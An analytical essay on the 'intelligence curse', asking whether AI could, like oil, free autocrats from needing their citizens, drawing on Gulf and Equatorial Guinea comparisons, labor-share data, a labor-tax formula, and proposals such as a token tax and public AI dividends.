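*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine that applies the lessons of oil to AI, compares countries that used similar wealth very differently. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Its fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But Norway already had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and a free press when it found oil. The essays cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found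 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Autocrats have also made different choices about how to use resource income. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had just over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, Sultan Qaboos expanded public services, and child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle around President Teodoro Obiang kept the money, and the rate fell only from 263 to 109.

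The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain the difference by the threats that rulers face. Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion in Dhofar province that communist South Yemen supported, so he had a strong reason to win people over. In 2011, as protests spread across the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king similarly announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, wages and other benefits, along with 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry.

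Oil income therefore does not always leave people poor. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write in *Position*, a paper proposing a tax on AI use, that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both generosity and neglect kept an autocrat in office, though generosity costs more. Qaboos, who gave Omanis hospitals but not the power to remove him, ruled until he died in 2020. Obiang, who neglected the people of Equatorial Guinea, passed 45 years in power in 2024.

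### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine argue that governments invest in people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. If AI could do most jobs more cheaply than people, a state could tax AI companies instead of workers. Many parents might still want human teachers, but the state would gain little by paying for schools. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that many economists think oil and minerals bring.

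Drago and Laine expect AI's effect to be stronger than oil's. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and train its people for them, because oil runs out. AI does not, and it could also replace soldiers and officials. They think the Gulf's generosity would be unstable in an AI economy, because a ruler with constant surveillance and armed drones would no longer have to fear a revolt. However, Gulf rulers have kept up their welfare states for half a century, including long periods without serious rebellion, so habit, religion or the wish for popularity may matter too.

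Competition between states could push even reluctant governments in this direction. *The Intelligence Curse* draws on a 2024 paper, *Anarchy as Architect*, which argues that states must adopt whatever form of society helps them survive against rivals. Bronze was scarce and gave power to a small elite of charioteers, but iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies of ordinary people, and economic inequality fell. The example shows how a technology can change the number of people a ruler needs, but being needed doesn't necessarily give ordinary people political power, since emperors commanded iron-armed armies for centuries.

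Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, obey and take part. If companies and officials hand these roles to AI one at a time, each time for reasons that seem sensible, people could lose their influence without anyone planning it. The losses could reinforce each other. For example, companies that make money from AI could spend some of it lobbying for laws that favor further use of AI.

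This argument is less comforting for autocrats than the intelligence curse is. A dictator who leaves planning, policing and military decisions to AI may approve decisions that no one in the government understands. The regime might keep its name and flag while the ruler had little control over it.

AI would free autocrats from economic pressure only if it replaced most labor, the state collected the resulting income, and rulers could use force without relying on many people. The third condition is far from met, because rulers still need human soldiers and police, as Iran's did in January 2026. The first two are easier to measure.

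### How far AI has replaced workers

Workers still received about 52 percent of world income in 2024, down 1.6 percentage points since 2004, according to estimates by the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. In American business outside farming, their share fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. AI cannot explain most of this decline, because the share had already dropped below 57 percent by 2016.

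The effect on jobs is clearer for young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined American payroll records and found a 16 percent relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no such decline. Irwin and colleagues describe this as a 16 percent rise in unemployment, but the study counted jobs, and some of these young people may have found work elsewhere.

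The Budget Lab at Yale, a research center, found in October 2025 that AI had not noticeably disrupted the American labor market as a whole. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so this finding may well understate the current effect. But even a much larger effect would leave most people employed and most governments dependent on what workers produce.

If AI did replace most labor, taxes on work could no longer support a government. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise by taxing labor:

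maximum labor tax revenue / total output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. The elasticity ε measures how much people cut back on taxed work when they keep less of their pay. The table uses an invented value of 0.5 for ε.

| Share of income going to capital | Most that labor taxes could raise, as a share of output |
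|---|---|
| 40% | 46% |
| 80% | 18% |
| 95% | 5% |

These are upper limits, and real governments collect much less. With capital's share at 95 percent, even a government that taxed as much as it could would have to get nearly all its revenue from sources other than labor. In the treasury example, the 100 from labor would shrink to almost nothing, and so would the cost of repressing the people who used to provide it.

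### Who would collect the income

Some autocracies could make this change without redesigning their taxes. In 2024, only about 8 percent of China's tax revenue came from personal income tax, while about 23 percent came from tax on company profits and 38 percent from value-added tax, a tax on sales. The government depends on workers because they make and buy the goods it taxes. But if AI made the goods and other companies bought them, many of the same taxes would still raise money.

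For now, the Chinese government could collect little from AI. A fifth of the AI industry's 900 billion yuan in 2024 would have been 180 billion yuan, or about 1 percent of the government's tax revenue. By comparison, Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its state revenue from oil, according to Drago and Laine. At the Chinese AI industry's recent growth rate of 24 percent a year, the 180 billion yuan would take about 18 years to reach half of 2024 tax revenue. AI income could grow faster, and the state could also tax other companies that use AI to cut costs. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2026 White House report in which estimates of AI's effect on world output range from 1 to 45 percent.

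AI may also produce smaller rents than its usefulness suggests. A barrel of oil that costs $10 to pump may sell for $70, and the state can keep most of the difference because nobody else can pump that oil. An AI company can charge far more than its costs only while its rivals offer nothing similar. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download, which pushes prices down toward the cost of chips and electricity. Most of the gains then go to the companies and people who use AI, and the state has to collect them through ordinary taxes. A ruler could create larger rents by giving one company a monopoly, but would probably get worse AI.

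The owners of AI's scarce inputs might collect the rents instead. AI needs advanced chips, data centers and a lot of electricity, and Irwin and colleagues point out that a few rich countries control most of the advanced chips. Other countries have to rent them. A dictator who rents AI from abroad pays rents instead of receiving them, and the supplier can cut off access, as Anthropic briefly did under an American order in June 2026. Few autocracies could become AI rentier states on their own. China is the most likely to do so, although it has struggled to make the most advanced chips. Some Gulf monarchies have the money and energy to try.

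An autocracy with its own chips and power plants might be safer than an oil exporter. A fall in the world oil price can halve a government's income within months, but income from AI that runs factories, farms and offices at home would not depend on a single world price. The government would also need less hard currency if AI helped it make goods it used to import.

### Angry citizens and faster rivals

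Oil rarely took away people's jobs. Gulf governments used oil revenue to create comfortable public jobs for their citizens, while foreigners did much of the hard work. AI could instead put millions of people out of work, and people often resent losing something more than never having had it.

Unemployed people also risk less by protesting, because they have no earnings to lose. If the government pays them a benefit that it can take away, they have something to lose again, so a ruler could use welfare payments to control people as well as to calm them.

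But the unemployed cannot strike. Iran's oil workers hurt the Shah by striking because the economy needed them, and a general strike helped Uruguay's opposition in 1984 for the same reason. If machines did most of the work, a strike by everyone else would hardly reduce output, and citizens would lose one of their strongest peaceful methods of protest. They could still block roads, damage data centers or win over soldiers, and they might turn to more violent methods.

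History suggests that governments can survive this kind of anger for a long time. Irwin and colleagues cite "Engels' pause", a period from about 1790 to 1830 when output per worker in Britain grew quickly but real wages stagnated. When textile workers known as Luddites began breaking machines in 1811, the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and hanged some of the leaders. Parliament gave more people the vote in 1832, but not most workers. Britain needed its workers throughout this period, and a government that didn't need its workers might concede even less.

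Repressive states may also fall behind freer ones, as the Soviet Union did. Whether AI would prevent this depends on how much people still contribute. If human scientists, managers and founders remain useful, a country that drives them away will grow more slowly. If AI does nearly all of this work, losing them will matter less, and a large autocracy with plenty of chips and electricity could keep up. It could still fall behind because of trade restrictions or bad decisions by its ruler. For some years, it seems most likely that AI will do part of this work and people the rest, so repression would still slow growth.

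### Token taxes and shared ownership

Irwin and colleagues want AI governance researchers to prioritize studying a "token tax". Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write, and many AI companies already charge by the token. With a 10 percent tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the customer's country, so countries without AI companies would benefit too.

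Companies could cheat by reporting too few tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud companies running the models first check the numbers without looking inside the models. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate based on average use, much as Norway uses standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only this inspection would work today, and companies don't want to reveal how their models work. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers could avoid the tax altogether.

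The tax also faces economic and political objections. It might slow the spread of cheap AI or drive companies abroad. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies, and could do so again. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, and that the tax start only when AI brings very large profits. They also say governments should pass the law while they still have a reason to care about citizens, but a government that later stopped caring could repeal it.

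A token tax would do little to make a state depend on its workers. To avoid discouraging investment, it would exempt AI that one business sells to another, so a company that replaced its accountants with AI would not pay it. Revenue would still depend partly on consumers, since people with no money buy few tokens. A democracy could use the revenue to support people who lose their jobs, but an autocracy would gain another source of income that does not depend on its citizens' work.

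Broad ownership would give citizens an income of their own from AI, for example through shares in AI companies or a public fund that pays everyone a dividend. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built from oil revenue since 1982. Drago and Laine worry that a country that taxed its AI companies to support everyone would fall behind countries that did not.

The bigger problem in an autocracy is that the ruler can take the money back. In December 2010, Iran's government began paying almost every citizen about $45 a month to make up for higher fuel and bread prices. It did not raise the payment as prices climbed, so inflation soon destroyed most of its value. Owning shares protects people only if courts will defend their ownership against the government, and citizens who could rely on such courts would already have some power over their rulers.

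Drago and Laine themselves prefer technology that keeps people economically useful, so that they can earn money and compete with those in power. This would preserve the tie in the treasury example more directly than any tax or dividend. But it works only while people with AI produce more than AI alone. After that, employers will have no economic reason to keep paying people.

Autocrats have little reason to adopt any of these measures, since each would make them more dependent on people they want to control. Drago and Laine accept this and conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse. Their remedies might help democracies stay democratic, but they offer much less to people living under a ruler they cannot remove.
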